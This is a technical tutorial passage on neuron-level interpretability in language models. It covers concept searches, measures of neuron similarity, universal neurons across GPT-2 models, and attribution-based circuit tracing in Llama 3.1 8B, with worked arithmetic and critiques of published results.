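No existing index supports every kind of search on one model, so this example uses Garde and colleagues' six-layer model for the graphs and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the rest. The first step is to check which spellings are single tokens. " apple", " Apple" and " apples" may each need a separate search.

The graph search returns the eight neurons mentioned earlier. It would miss a neuron for fruit in general if the neuron's activation didn't peak on "apple" in any of its top texts. It would also miss neurons that predict "apple", because their graphs contain the words that come before it.

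The description search would use two separate queries, "apples and other fruit" and "Apple, the technology company". This should find the general fruit neurons that the graphs miss. It would miss a neuron whose description covers only its other meanings, and it would probably return neurons for technology companies that never fire on " Apple".

Running the model takes more preparation. A reasonable start is ten sentences about the fruit and ten about the company, with the activations read at the word itself. Each sentence also needs a control that replaces the word with another. For the fruit, "orange" is a better control than "pear", because "pear" would also change "an" to "a", and neurons that respond to the article would look like neurons for apples. One can then keep the neurons that are in the top 0.1 per cent of their range in at least eight of the ten sentences but not in the controls.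 To find neurons that predict the company's name, one would end a prompt with "The iPhone is made by" and rank neurons by their attribution to " Apple". These searches would miss any neuron for a use that the sentences don't cover, such as "the Big Apple".

The last step is to project the neurons' gate, input and output vectors onto the tokens " apple" and " Apple" and look at the highest and lowest scores in each list. This can find neurons for uses of the word that the test sentences left out. It would miss neurons that detect the subject from surrounding words, and polysemantic neurons for which apples are a minor meaning. In Llama's early layers, scores from the output table would mean little, so one should use the input table there.

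Comparing the lists gives a rough estimate of how many neurons are still missing, as long as both searches are for the same kind of neuron. Suppose testing confirms that 30 neurons from the description search and 40 from the sentences fire on " apple", with 12 on both lists. The sentences found 12 of the description search's 30, or 40 per cent. If they also found 40 per cent of all such neurons, the total would be 100, and the 58 found so far would leave about 42 undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because neurons that respond clearly to apples are easy to find either way, so the lists overlap more than they would by chance.

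## Finding neurons that behave alike

A search for "apple" may turn up 58 neurons, but some could be near copies of each other, so there may be far fewer different detectors. Copies also complicate experiments. Foote and colleagues point out that a model can spread a concept such as toxicity over several neurons, so ablating one of them may change little. They suggest finding the similar neurons first and ablating them together.

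There are several ways to measure how alike two neurons are, and they can disagree.

| Measure | What a high value means | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens in neuron graphs | Both fire on the same words in the same context | The graphs cover only the top texts |
| Correlation of activations over a corpus | Both rise and fall on the same tokens | A few very strong activations can dominate |
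| Cosine similarity of input weights | Both look for the same direction in the residual stream | One may need a much stronger match before it fires |
| Cosine similarity of output weights | Both push the stream the same way | They may do so on unrelated text |
| Closeness of descriptions | Someone described both in similar terms | The descriptions may be wrong |

Suppose two ReLU neurons have the same input weights but different biases. (A bias is a constant that models such as GPT-2 add to the weighted sum of a neuron's inputs.) Neuron A's bias is −1 and neuron B's is −5. On five tokens with weighted sums of 0, 2, 3, 4 and 6, A's activations are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, while B's are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The cosine similarity of their input weights is 1 and the correlation of their activations is 0.81. If a neuron counts as active at 20 per cent of its maximum or more, A is active on four tokens and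 B on one of those four, an overlap of 0.25. The three measures differ because B detects the same thing as A but fires only on the clearest cases.

Comparing neurons by their input weights can also give different results from comparing them by their output weights. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a cluster of rarely active SAE features with nearly identical encoder weights, which determine when a feature fires. On one input, 95 per cent of them fired. Their decoder weights, which determine what each feature writes, differed.

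Cosine similarity is most reliable for comparing neurons in the same layer, since a direction in the residual stream can represent different things early and late in the model. It is useless for comparing neurons from separately trained models, because the same direction need not represent the same thing in both.

### Overlap between neuron graphs

Suppose neuron A's graph contains "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cow", and neuron B's contains only "dog" and "cat". The two shared words are 50 per cent of A's words and 100 per cent of B's. If the similarity score is the larger share, it is 1, as if the neurons were identical. Dividing the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two graphs combined gives 2/4, or 0.5.

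Garde and colleagues describe DeepDecipher's similarity score as the "two-way maximum proportion of overlapping nodes". This seems to mean that DeepDecipher finds the share of each graph's nodes that also appear in the other graph and uses the larger share. If so, a graph with a single token gets a perfect score with every graph that contains the token, so it helps to check whether the two graphs are about the same size when using these scores.

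Keeping both shares is better because together they show which neuron is more specific. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) calculated them for SAE features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Small, counting tokens of running text instead of words in a graph. One feature in layer 2 responds to mentions of lamb. At least 99.9 per cent of the time that it fires, two features in layer 1 are also active, one for animals such as sheep and one for the word "Lamb" next to certain suffixes. The lamb feature need not fire whenever the animal feature does, since text about sheep often doesn't mention lamb.

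Foote and colleagues compared the graphs of all 18,432 neurons in their six-layer model, about 170 million pairs. They looked for pairs that overlapped by more than 90 per cent on both context tokens and activating tokens, and found only 60. In one of them, a neuron in layer 1 and a neuron in layer 4 have identical graphs.

The model probably has more than 60 pairs of similar neurons. Each graph is built from the 20 texts, out of about two million, that activate the neuron most strongly, so two neurons that detect the same thing with slightly different strengths could have no top text in common. But a shared graph doesn't prove that two neurons are the same. Foote and colleagues say that the neurons in layers 1 and 4 behave identically, although N2G's graphs predict activations in layer 4 poorly. Correlating the two neurons' activations on ordinary text would be a better test.

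### Correlation over a corpus

Correlation doesn't need a graph or a description, and it takes every token into account. It also doesn't require storing the activations. For two neurons with activations x and y on n tokens, the formula used earlier for simulation scores can be rewritten as

r = (Σxy − n·x̄·ȳ) ÷ √((Σx² − n·x̄²) × (Σy² − n·ȳ²))

A program can update these sums as it reads the text, without storing the activations. In the example with two biases, Σxy is 5 and n·x̄·ȳ is 5 × 2.2 × 0.2 = 2.2, so the numerator is 2.8. The denominator is √(14.8 × 0.8) = 3.44, so the correlation is again 0.81.

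Comparing one neuron with every other neuron in Llama-3-8B requires storing only a few sums per neuron, or a few megabytes in total. At the speed of the Llama-3-8B collection, processing 20 million tokens would take about half an hour. Comparing all pairs requires far more memory, about 420 gigabytes for the products alone at four bytes each. Comparing each layer only with itself and the next one reduces that to about 39 gigabytes, but misses pairs like the one in layers 1 and 4.

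### Universal neurons

The largest study of this kind, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), compared neurons across five GPT-2 Medium models with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one model, the researchers looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens from the Pile. They used running sums, so they didn't have to store the activations. They say that storing them for two models would take 36 petabytes, which seems to be a mistake, since four bytes per activation gives about 79 terabytes.

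With so many candidates, even a neuron without a real counterpart will have a best match. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer with random mixtures of them. A neuron's excess correlation is

average best correlation with a neuron − average best correlation with a mixture

Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four models have correlations of 0.75, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.71, which average 0.74. If the average for mixtures is 0.20, the neuron's excess is 0.54. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no cut-off is principled.

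1,253 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) passed. The share was 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 Small. The best and worst of a universal neuron's four matches differed by only 0.105 on average, so a neuron with a close match in one model usually had one in all of them. The matches also tended to be at similar depths.

At least 95 per cent of neurons therefore have no close counterpart by this standard, even though the models differ only in their random seeds. Someone who has worked out what L10/N500 does in one model can't expect to find a matching neuron in another. The models may still learn the same things, because combinations of neurons could match where single neurons don't.

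The universal neurons turned out to be unusually easy to interpret. Their readings are negative on most tokens and occasionally very high, as one would expect of neurons that detect one uncommon thing. Gurnee and colleagues inspected many by hand, then wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit. Each test measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation disappears once the answer is known:

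1 − (average variance within the "yes" and "no" groups ÷ total variance)

Suppose 1 per cent of tokens contain a digit, and a neuron's activation averages 5 on those tokens and 0 on the rest, with a variance of 0.04 within each group. The total variance is 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 25 ≈ 0.29, so whether a token contains a digit explains 86 per cent of the variance.

These were the most common families:

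| Family | What activates the neuron | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | One word or part of a word | Mostly the first two layers |
| Alphabet, a kind of unigram neuron | A single letter and, more weakly, tokens that begin with it | Found for 18 of 26 letters |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma | Mostly layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
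| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
| Semantic | A subject or kind of text, such as places in Japan or medical abstracts | Not given |

The semantic family is probably the least complete, because it is difficult to write an automatic test for a subject.

### Neurons with the same role

Gurnee and colleagues also grouped neurons by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and have little effect on most others. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for instance by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. In all five models, prediction neurons become more common after about the halfway point, and suppression neurons predominate in the last layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters show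 much the same pattern, so these roles recur across models more reliably than individual neurons do.

A few neurons affect the model's confidence instead of favouring particular tokens. L23/N945 has large output weights but almost no direct effect on the tokens' scores. When active, it makes the residual stream vector longer, and the final normalisation then shrinks everything else in the vector. If this reduces two tokens' scores from 4 and 0 to 2 and 0, the first token's probability falls from 98 to 88 per cent, but it is still the more likely of the two. L22/N2882 writes in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine of −0.886) and makes the model more confident. Gurnee and colleagues call these entropy and anti-entropy neurons. They also saw cases where raising the entropy neuron's activation made the model more confident, so this account is incomplete. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues later studied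 entropy neurons in more detail in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* and described another group that affects confidence, which they call token frequency neurons.

Another group of neurons controls how much an attention head attends to the marker at the start of the text. In a typical head, the marker contributes a vector about 19 times shorter than an average token's, so a neuron that draws the head's attention to the marker largely switches the head off.

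### Why a model would keep near copies

Foote and colleagues offer two explanations for their 60 pairs. One is superposition, in which each neuron takes part in several combinations, so two neurons could share one meaning but differ in their others. The other is dropout, a technique that randomly sets some values to zero during training, and training with it might produce spare copies of important neurons.

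These explanations lead to different predictions. If superposition is responsible, there should be text on which only one of the two neurons is active, and this text should have a pattern of its own. It may be missing from the top examples, so one would have to look at weaker activations or a larger corpus. If dropout is responsible, the two neurons should have similar activations on almost all text, and such pairs should be rarer in a model trained without dropout.

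Gurnee and colleagues also found many near copies in their GPT-2 models, including 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of the text, but dropout is an unlikely explanation there. These models apply dropout to the MLP's output, after the output weights have mixed the neurons together. Each dropped value removes part of both copies' contributions, so having a second copy doesn't protect against dropout. The six-layer model may be different.

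Gurnee and colleagues suggest three more explanations:

- **Weight decay.** Training penalises the squares of the weights, so one output vector of length 2 costs 4, while two of length 1 cost 2 in total. The second neuron also needs input weights, which use up some or all of the saving.
- **Leftovers.** A neuron may have been useful earlier in training and never changed.
- **Averaging.** If several neurons detect the same thing with partly independent errors, their combined estimate is more accurate than any one of them.

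Very few of the near copies have nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues take this as evidence for averaging and for neurons that share a frequent meaning but differ in rarer ones. Comparing the errors of two copies could help tell these explanations apart. If the errors occur on unrelated tokens, averaging is more likely.

Another possible explanation for the pair in layers 1 and 4 is that the later neuron reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Ablating the layer 1 neuron would show whether the layer 4 neuron still fires.

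### Later tests of universal neurons

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five GPT-2 Small models through training, using 5 million tokens. The share of universal neurons depends heavily on the cut-off:

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
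| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons had therefore formed by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. More than 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers the figure was more than 90 per cent.

Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. This would mean that about 94 per cent of the neurons do almost nothing, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the comparison used a smaller sample of the other neurons. A fair control group would have weights of similar size, since universal neurons tend to have larger weights, and would come from the same layers, since ablating universal neurons had by far the largest effect in the first layer.

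*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a different rule to match neurons, in both language and vision models. Two neurons from different models form a pair only if each is the other's most correlated neuron. If A's best match is X, with a correlation of 0.6, but X's best match is B, at 0.8, then A and X aren't a pair. Each neuron therefore has at most one partner, which prevents one generic neuron from being matched to hundreds of others. However, this also means that five near copies in one model and a single equivalent neuron in another would produce only one pair. The rule also needs a minimum correlation, because the most correlated pair is always mutual, even in random data.

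Both tests with GPT-2 used plain neurons. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is meaningful only together with its output vector, so two separately trained models could have the same gated neuron with a correlation of −1. Because a search for the highest correlation would miss this match, one should rank matches between gated neurons by the absolute value of the correlation.

### From pairs to groups

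Two neurons that are each similar to a third may not be similar to each other, which complicates grouping. If neurons A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.8² − (1 − 0.8²) = 0.28. Linking every pair whose correlation is above a cut-off can therefore put two neurons with little in common in the same group.

Balcells and colleagues used community detection to find groups with many more links inside them than to the rest of the network. Some of these groups are chains of nearly identical SAE features, one per layer. In one chain about panic, neighbouring features have correlations of 0.96 to 0.99, but GPT-3.5's descriptions range from "instances of the word 'panic'" to words about urgency or crisis. A description that doesn't fit those of the feature's close neighbours is worth checking, and Balcells and colleagues found some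 wrong descriptions this way.

Another method is to cluster the descriptions themselves, using the same kind of vectors as a description search. This takes little compute and can group neurons for the same subject even if they fire on different words. But the clusters depend on how the descriptions are worded. A neuron that fires on years and one that fires on prices may both be described as "numbers" and never fire on the same token. Stock phrases such as "related to" make unrelated descriptions look more alike, so it helps to remove them first. Neuron 0 in layer 0 of GPT-2 Small would go in a different cluster with GPT-4 Turbo's description than with GPT-5's.

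Descriptions based on activating text also give little information about how a feature affects the model's output. Neuronpedia describes one Gemma-2-2B feature as "website content/code", but the tokens it promotes most include old spellings such as "becauſe" and "againſt". A cluster of features for web code would probably still include this feature.

To check a cluster of descriptions, one can correlate the activations of its neurons with each other and compare these correlations with those for random pairs of neurons from the same layers. If the correlations are about the same, the cluster is only a list of neurons with similar descriptions.

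### What viewers list as related

Different viewers show similar-looking lists of related neurons but use different measures to produce them. DeepDecipher uses the tokens in neuron graphs. Gerstner and Schütze say the list in OpenAI's neuron viewer is "apparently based on weight similarity", but OpenAI describes it as the neurons in earlier and later layers with the strongest connections. A strong connection means that one neuron writes in a direction the other reads. One could then influence the other's activity without both responding to the same text, so the list is a poor way to find neurons that behave alike.

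Neuronpedia has a panel called "Top Features by Cosine Similarity". For one Gemma-2-2B feature, the panel compares only features in the SAE for the same layer, so it can't reveal a near copy in the next layer. The panel also appears for GPT-2 Small neurons, but its heading doesn't indicate whether it compares input or output weights. If the panel gives values, a reader can use the model's public weights to calculate both cosines between the neuron and the first one listed, then see which matches the panel's value.

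These lists are also a good source of near misses for testing a description. EleutherAI tests descriptions of SAE features on text that activates features with similar decoder directions. If a feature's description fits its neighbours' text equally well, the description is too broad. The same test should work for neurons.

### Same triggers, opposite effects

Neurons whose activations are correlated can have opposite effects on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons, which lower the probability of certain tokens, are active far more often when the next token really is one of those tokens. So a neuron that promotes years and one that suppresses them can be active on the same text. Gurnee and colleagues think that together they help the model judge how likely a year is. Someone who mistook both for copies of a "year neuron" and ablated them together might see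 almost no change and wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The check is to multiply the correlation of the activations by the cosine of the output vectors:

| Correlation | Output cosine | Product | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | They push the stream the same way |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.81 | They work against each other |
| −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.81 | They push the stream the same way |

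The last row makes sense for gated neurons because two neurons with opposite output vectors make the same change when one activation is positive and the other negative. For neurons in different models, one can instead compare the lists of tokens they promote, if the models share a vocabulary.

### Alike only at the top

Neuron graphs and lists of top examples can't show whether two neurons agree on weaker activations. Correlation covers those activations but gives them little weight. Suppose two neurons both reach 10 on the same 1 per cent of tokens. One also reaches 2 on another 2 per cent, about cricket, and the other reaches 2 on a different 2 per cent, about tax. Their correlation is 0.92, although each neuron is inactive on two thirds of the tokens that activate the other.

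To catch this, one can recalculate the correlation without the tokens on which either neuron is above half its maximum. In this example it drops to −0.02. Counting the tokens on which the neurons are active also works. If an activation of 2 counts as active, both neurons are active on 1 per cent of tokens and at least one is active on 5 per cent, which gives an overlap of 0.2.

### Common tokens and rare ones

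The marker at the start of a text can make unrelated neurons look alike. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 50 on the marker, which appears once in every 512 tokens, and their activations on other tokens vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.83, all of it due to the marker. Gurnee and colleagues excluded the marker, padding and line breaks when they computed correlations, and any comparison of neurons should do the same.

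Ordinary words such as "the" have a milder effect. To test whether two neurons share more than a response to the same words, one can subtract each neuron's average activation on each token from its activations on that token, then correlate the remainders. If the correlation falls from 0.7 to 0.1, the neurons respond similarly to certain words but not to their context. That is still a real similarity if both are unigram neurons.

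Common tokens also inflate the overlap between neuron graphs. In Garde and colleagues' six-layer model, a search for "the" returns 1,976 neurons and a search for "dream" returns four. Nearly two million pairs of neurons therefore share "the", while only six pairs share "dream". A simple correction is to weight each shared token by ln(number of neurons ÷ number of graphs with the token), which gives "the" a weight of 2.2 and "dream" a weight of 8.4.

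Very rare activity can make a correlation misleadingly high. If two neurons or features each fire on three tokens out of ten million and share two of them, their correlation is about 0.67, which could easily come from one duplicated page. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations may be spurious when two features fire together fewer than about ten times. Recording the number of shared firings and the number of different documents they come from next to every correlation helps identify these cases.

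## Tracing influence from neuron to neuron

Two neurons can be closely related without firing on the same text. A neuron that fires on "Dallas" may add a vector to the residual stream that makes a later neuron for Texas more active, even if the later neuron also fires on hundreds of other words. The correlation between their activations could still be low, because it measures whether the activations rise and fall together, not whether one neuron influences the other.

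### Comparing the weights

The simplest way to look for influence needs no text. An earlier neuron always writes in the direction of its output vector, and a later neuron measures how far the stream points along its input vector. The dot product of these two vectors is how much the later neuron's weighted sum rises for each unit of the earlier neuron's activation:

connection = w_out of the earlier neuron · w_in of the later neuron

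The plain neuron in the opening section had an activation of 0.666 and the output vector (0.5, −1, 0). If a later neuron has the input vector (2, −1, 1), the connection is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the earlier neuron adds 0.666 × 2 ≈ 1.33 to the later one's sum.

If the later neuron is gated, we have to calculate two connections. Suppose (2, −1, 1) is its gate vector and (0, 1, 2) is its input vector, which gives a second connection of −1. The earlier neuron then raises the gate reading by 1.33 and lowers the input reading by 0.67. If the gate and input readings would otherwise have been 2 and 3, the later neuron's activation rises from 5.28 to about 7.5. If they would have been 2 and 0.5, it falls from 0.88 to −0.53. The weights are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the earlier neuron strengthens the later one or reverses the sign of its activation.

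The weights also don't show whether either neuron is active. An earlier neuron with an activation of zero adds nothing, however strong the connection. If a later ReLU neuron's inputs would otherwise sum to −5, an extra 1.33 raises the sum to −3.67 and the neuron stays off.

Normalisation changes the size of the effect. Llama models divide the stream by the root mean square of its values before each MLP. If the root mean square is 4, the push of 1.33 shrinks to 0.33. The root mean square varies from token to token, so the size of the effect does too.

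The dot product's biggest omission is attention. It describes two neurons at the same token, where the stream carries the earlier neuron's output straight to the later one. If the neurons are at different tokens, an attention head has to move the output between them, and the head's weights change the output's direction. Suppose a head shifts every number one place to the right, turning (0.5, −1, 0) into (0, 0.5, −1). The dot product with (2, −1, 1) is now −1.5 instead of 2. If the later token gives the earlier one an attention weight of 0.4, the connection is −0.6, so the first neuron here excites the second at the same token but inhibits it at a later one. The result differs from head to head, and information can pass through several heads.

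Strong connections can also arise by chance. In Llama-3-8B, where the stream has 4,096 numbers, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. Among 14,336 random vectors, one for each neuron in a later layer, the highest cosine would be around 0.06. A list of connected neurons, like the one in OpenAI's viewer, always has a top entry, so it's worth comparing that entry's cosine with this chance level before treating the connection as meaningful.

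### Activation times gradient

In their paper on sparse neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues measure influence on a particular prompt instead. They start with each neuron's attribution to the output:

attribution = activation × gradient of the output score with respect to that activation

The gradient is how much the score would change per unit of change in the activation. It passes back through everything between the neuron and the output, so it reflects how attention, normalisation and later neurons behave on that prompt.

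Ordinary gradients can give the wrong sign, though. Swish(−2) is −0.24, but the curve slopes slightly downwards there, with a gradient of −0.09. Multiplying −2 by −0.09 gives 0.18, which would credit the gate with a positive contribution when its actual value is negative. Arora and colleagues therefore calculate gradients in a linearised copy of the model, using a method called RelP. The copy treats these quantities as constants, fixed at their values on the prompt:

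| Operation | What the copy holds constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The number that divides the stream |
| Swish | The factor that multiplies the gate reading, 1 / (1 + e^−g) |
| Attention | The weight that each token gives to each earlier token |

For a gate reading of −2 the constant factor is 0.12, and −2 × 0.12 gives the correct −0.24.

Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two readings. With a gate reading of 2 and an input reading of 3, the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3 = 5.28. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 5.28 for the gate and 5.28 for the input, so the contributions add up to twice the activation. RelP halves each contribution, because otherwise attribution would double every time a path went through a gated MLP.

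The linearised copy produces exactly the same output as the original on the prompt, because only the backward calculation differs. But like the attribution of words to neurons described earlier, it leaves out a neuron's effect on where later tokens attend. It also leaves out a neuron's effect on the normalisation, so it would miss almost all the influence of a neuron like L23/N945 in GPT-2 Medium, which lowers the model's confidence by making the residual stream vector longer.

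### Edge weights and flow

The same calculation works between two neurons if the later neuron's activation takes the place of the output score:

edge weight = source's activation × gradient of the target's activation with respect to the source

The edge weight is in units of the target's activation, so edges into different targets aren't comparable. A source can supply most of a target that has no effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues therefore convert it to a flow:

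flow = (edge weight ÷ target's activation) × target's attribution

Suppose a source has an activation of 2 and the gradient is 0.6. The edge weight is their product, 1.2. If the target's activation is 4, the source supplies 30 per cent of it. If the target contributes 5 to the answer's score, the flow through this edge is 30 per cent of 5, or 1.5.

Dividing by the target's activation also handles negative activations in gated neurons. If the activation is −4 and the edge weight is −1.2, the source still supplies 30 per cent of the activation and the flow is still 1.5. From the edge weight alone, the source would look like an inhibitor, but it strengthens the target's effect on this prompt.

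A source can also influence a target indirectly, through other neurons. Arora and colleagues tried including these indirect effects but got better results when they blocked gradients through the MLPs in between, which leaves only the direct effect. With indirect effects included, a chain from A to B to C would also produce an edge from A to C.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A list of neurons with high attribution is only a proposed circuit. To test it, one ablates neurons in the original model and sees whether the behaviour survives. There are two tests, and both use some measure m of the behaviour, such as the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one:

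faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m of the full model − m with nothing)

completeness = (m with everything except the circuit − m with nothing) ÷ (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"Nothing" means every neuron is at its average value. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with nothing and 4.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.95. If m is 1.2 with everything except the circuit, completeness is (1.2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness score is good, although the name suggests otherwise.

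The second test matters because of the near copies described in the previous section. If either of two copies is enough to produce the right answer, a circuit with only one of them can have a faithfulness close to 1. But removing that circuit leaves the other copy in place, so the completeness score will also be close to 1, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

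Arora and colleagues ran both tests on subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They used four sentence templates, including one with a relative clause between the subject and the verb. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, to find the neurons with the highest attribution. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. For these pairs, the formula uses the difference between a neuron's activations on the two sentences, so a neuron that is equally active on both gets an attribution of zero.

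About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token, so a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million neuron positions in this model. The circuit uses about 0.007 per cent of them.

The neurons in a larger, 500-node circuit also seem to fit the task. Those at the subject are mostly in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. L17/N4140, for example, is active on plural nouns in several languages. The neurons at the last word before the verb are in the late layers and respond to whether the verb is singular or plural.

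Earlier studies had concluded that neurons make poor circuits, partly because they tested the MLP's outputs, which are mixtures of neurons, rather than individual neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP outputs had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons to do as well, even though each layer has only 4,096 outputs to choose from, compared with 14,336 neurons.

The comparison with SAE features was closer. When Arora and colleagues used Integrated Gradients, an older method that averages the gradient over several steps between two activations, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. RelP eliminated this difference and needed one backward pass instead of ten. In tests on two Gemma 2 models with Integrated Gradients, neurons also came close to SAE features.

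The SAEs had one advantage in these tests, because their circuits could include the SAE's error term, the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reproduce. The error term counts as a node like any other feature, although it may carry a lot of information that nobody can interpret. However, the Llama comparison used only one public set of SAEs, and circuits from a better set might be smaller.

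The 200 neurons only have to decide whether the verb is singular or plural. The other neurons are fixed at their averages over the task's own sentences, so they still provide everything those sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. Arora and colleagues repeated some of the tests with the other neurons set to zero, and neurons still gave the smallest circuits. However, they compared neurons with SAE features only on subject-verb agreement.

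RelP's advantage over other attribution methods may also depend on the task. Arora and colleagues describe it as the best method on a separate benchmark, where the components are whole attention heads and MLPs, but in their table its average error is 0.08, the same as that of a plain gradient method.

### Checking the number of edges

Finding the neurons is easier than finding a manageable set of connections between them. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution and kept only the edges with the most flow. They report a faithfulness of over 80 per cent with about 100,000 edges, or "10% of the candidate edges".

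These two numbers don't agree. A thousand neurons form 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 pairs, which matches the maximum of 500,000 that Arora and colleagues give. Ten per cent of that is 50,000 edges, and 100,000 edges would be 20 per cent. As a percentage of possible edges, 100,000 would be even higher, because neurons in the same layer can't influence each other and a neuron at a later token can't influence one at an earlier token. Perhaps the true count is nearer 50,000 and Arora and colleagues rounded it to a power of ten.

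Either way, each neuron has an average of 50 to 100 outgoing edges, in a circuit that still fails to reproduce up to a fifth of the behaviour. A diagram with that many edges would be unreadable, so published diagrams show a small selection of them.

The main text reverses the rule for removing neurons, which matters to anyone repeating the test. The figure caption gives the version that makes sense, which is to remove a neuron once it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges.

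### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known circuit in this field answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the question through Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model retrieves Texas as an intermediate step, although a model could in principle have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. Arora and colleagues looked for the same step in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

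They started from the sum of the five highest token scores after "Answer:" and kept the 257 neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. In absolute value, these attributions add up to at least 128 per cent of the sum. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because when an early neuron acts through a later one, both get credit for the same effect. Attributions in different layers therefore shouldn't be added together.

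Summing the scores also affects which neurons appear. The five tokens probably included "Texas" and "Dallas" as well as "Austin", so a neuron that raises only the "Texas" score gets as much credit as one that raises the "Austin" score by the same amount. To learn why the model prefers "Austin" to "Dallas", it would be better to start from the difference between their scores.

From the 257 neurons, Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups:

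| Group | Neurons | Layers | What one or more of them respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | The word "capital" in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | The word "state", statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston, various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | Text about capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un" |

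The layers are in a plausible order, with Dallas first and Austin last. Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, though, so the name describes what they do on this prompt rather than what they respond to in general.

Arora and colleagues then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Zero turns a neuron off, 2 doubles its activation and −1 reverses its sign. They chose one multiplier for each group, and every group except "state" could change the model's top answer. The changes made sense. For example, with the Texas group suppressed, the model answered with the capital of the wrong state.

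This is better evidence for an intermediate step than the descriptions are. If the model went directly from Dallas to Austin, suppressing neurons for Texas shouldn't produce another state's capital. But a multiplier of −4 pushes neurons far outside their usual range, and choosing the best of several multipliers makes a change more likely. A good control would be to steer random groups of two to six neurons from the other 234, choosing the multiplier the same way.

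### One neuron and 50 questions

L23/N8079 has the highest attribution in the "say a capital" group. Its description refers to the phrase "is" when used about state capitals, and its activation on these questions is negative. Arora and colleagues took 50 questions like the one about Dallas, multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city.

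Steering this one neuron could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Huang and colleagues, who tested descriptions by intervention, found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer. The steering result shows that changing one neuron can alter the answer, at least when the neuron is selected for its attribution on the same task.

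The neuron seems to help determine what kind of answer the model gives, but it doesn't store any capitals. When it no longer pushes towards a capital, the model answers "Texas" to the Dallas question, so the model has already retrieved the state. Other neurons must provide the information that the capital of Texas is Austin.

### Neurons missing from the picture

The diagram of six groups leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, or 91 per cent. Some of them may matter more than the 23 it includes, because Arora and colleagues chose neurons partly for their descriptions, not only for their attribution. They also knew the categories beforehand from Lindsey and colleagues' work. The match between the groups and those categories is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The near-perfect faithfulness and completeness scores are for the agreement circuits, not for these 23 neurons.

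Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons before the analysis, each in a different layer between 2 and 23. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many tokens, so they don't help explain why one answer differs from another. Leaving them out of a diagram is reasonable, but a neuron that is always active can still be essential to the answer. Tests of a circuit should therefore keep these neurons active and report how much attribution they have.

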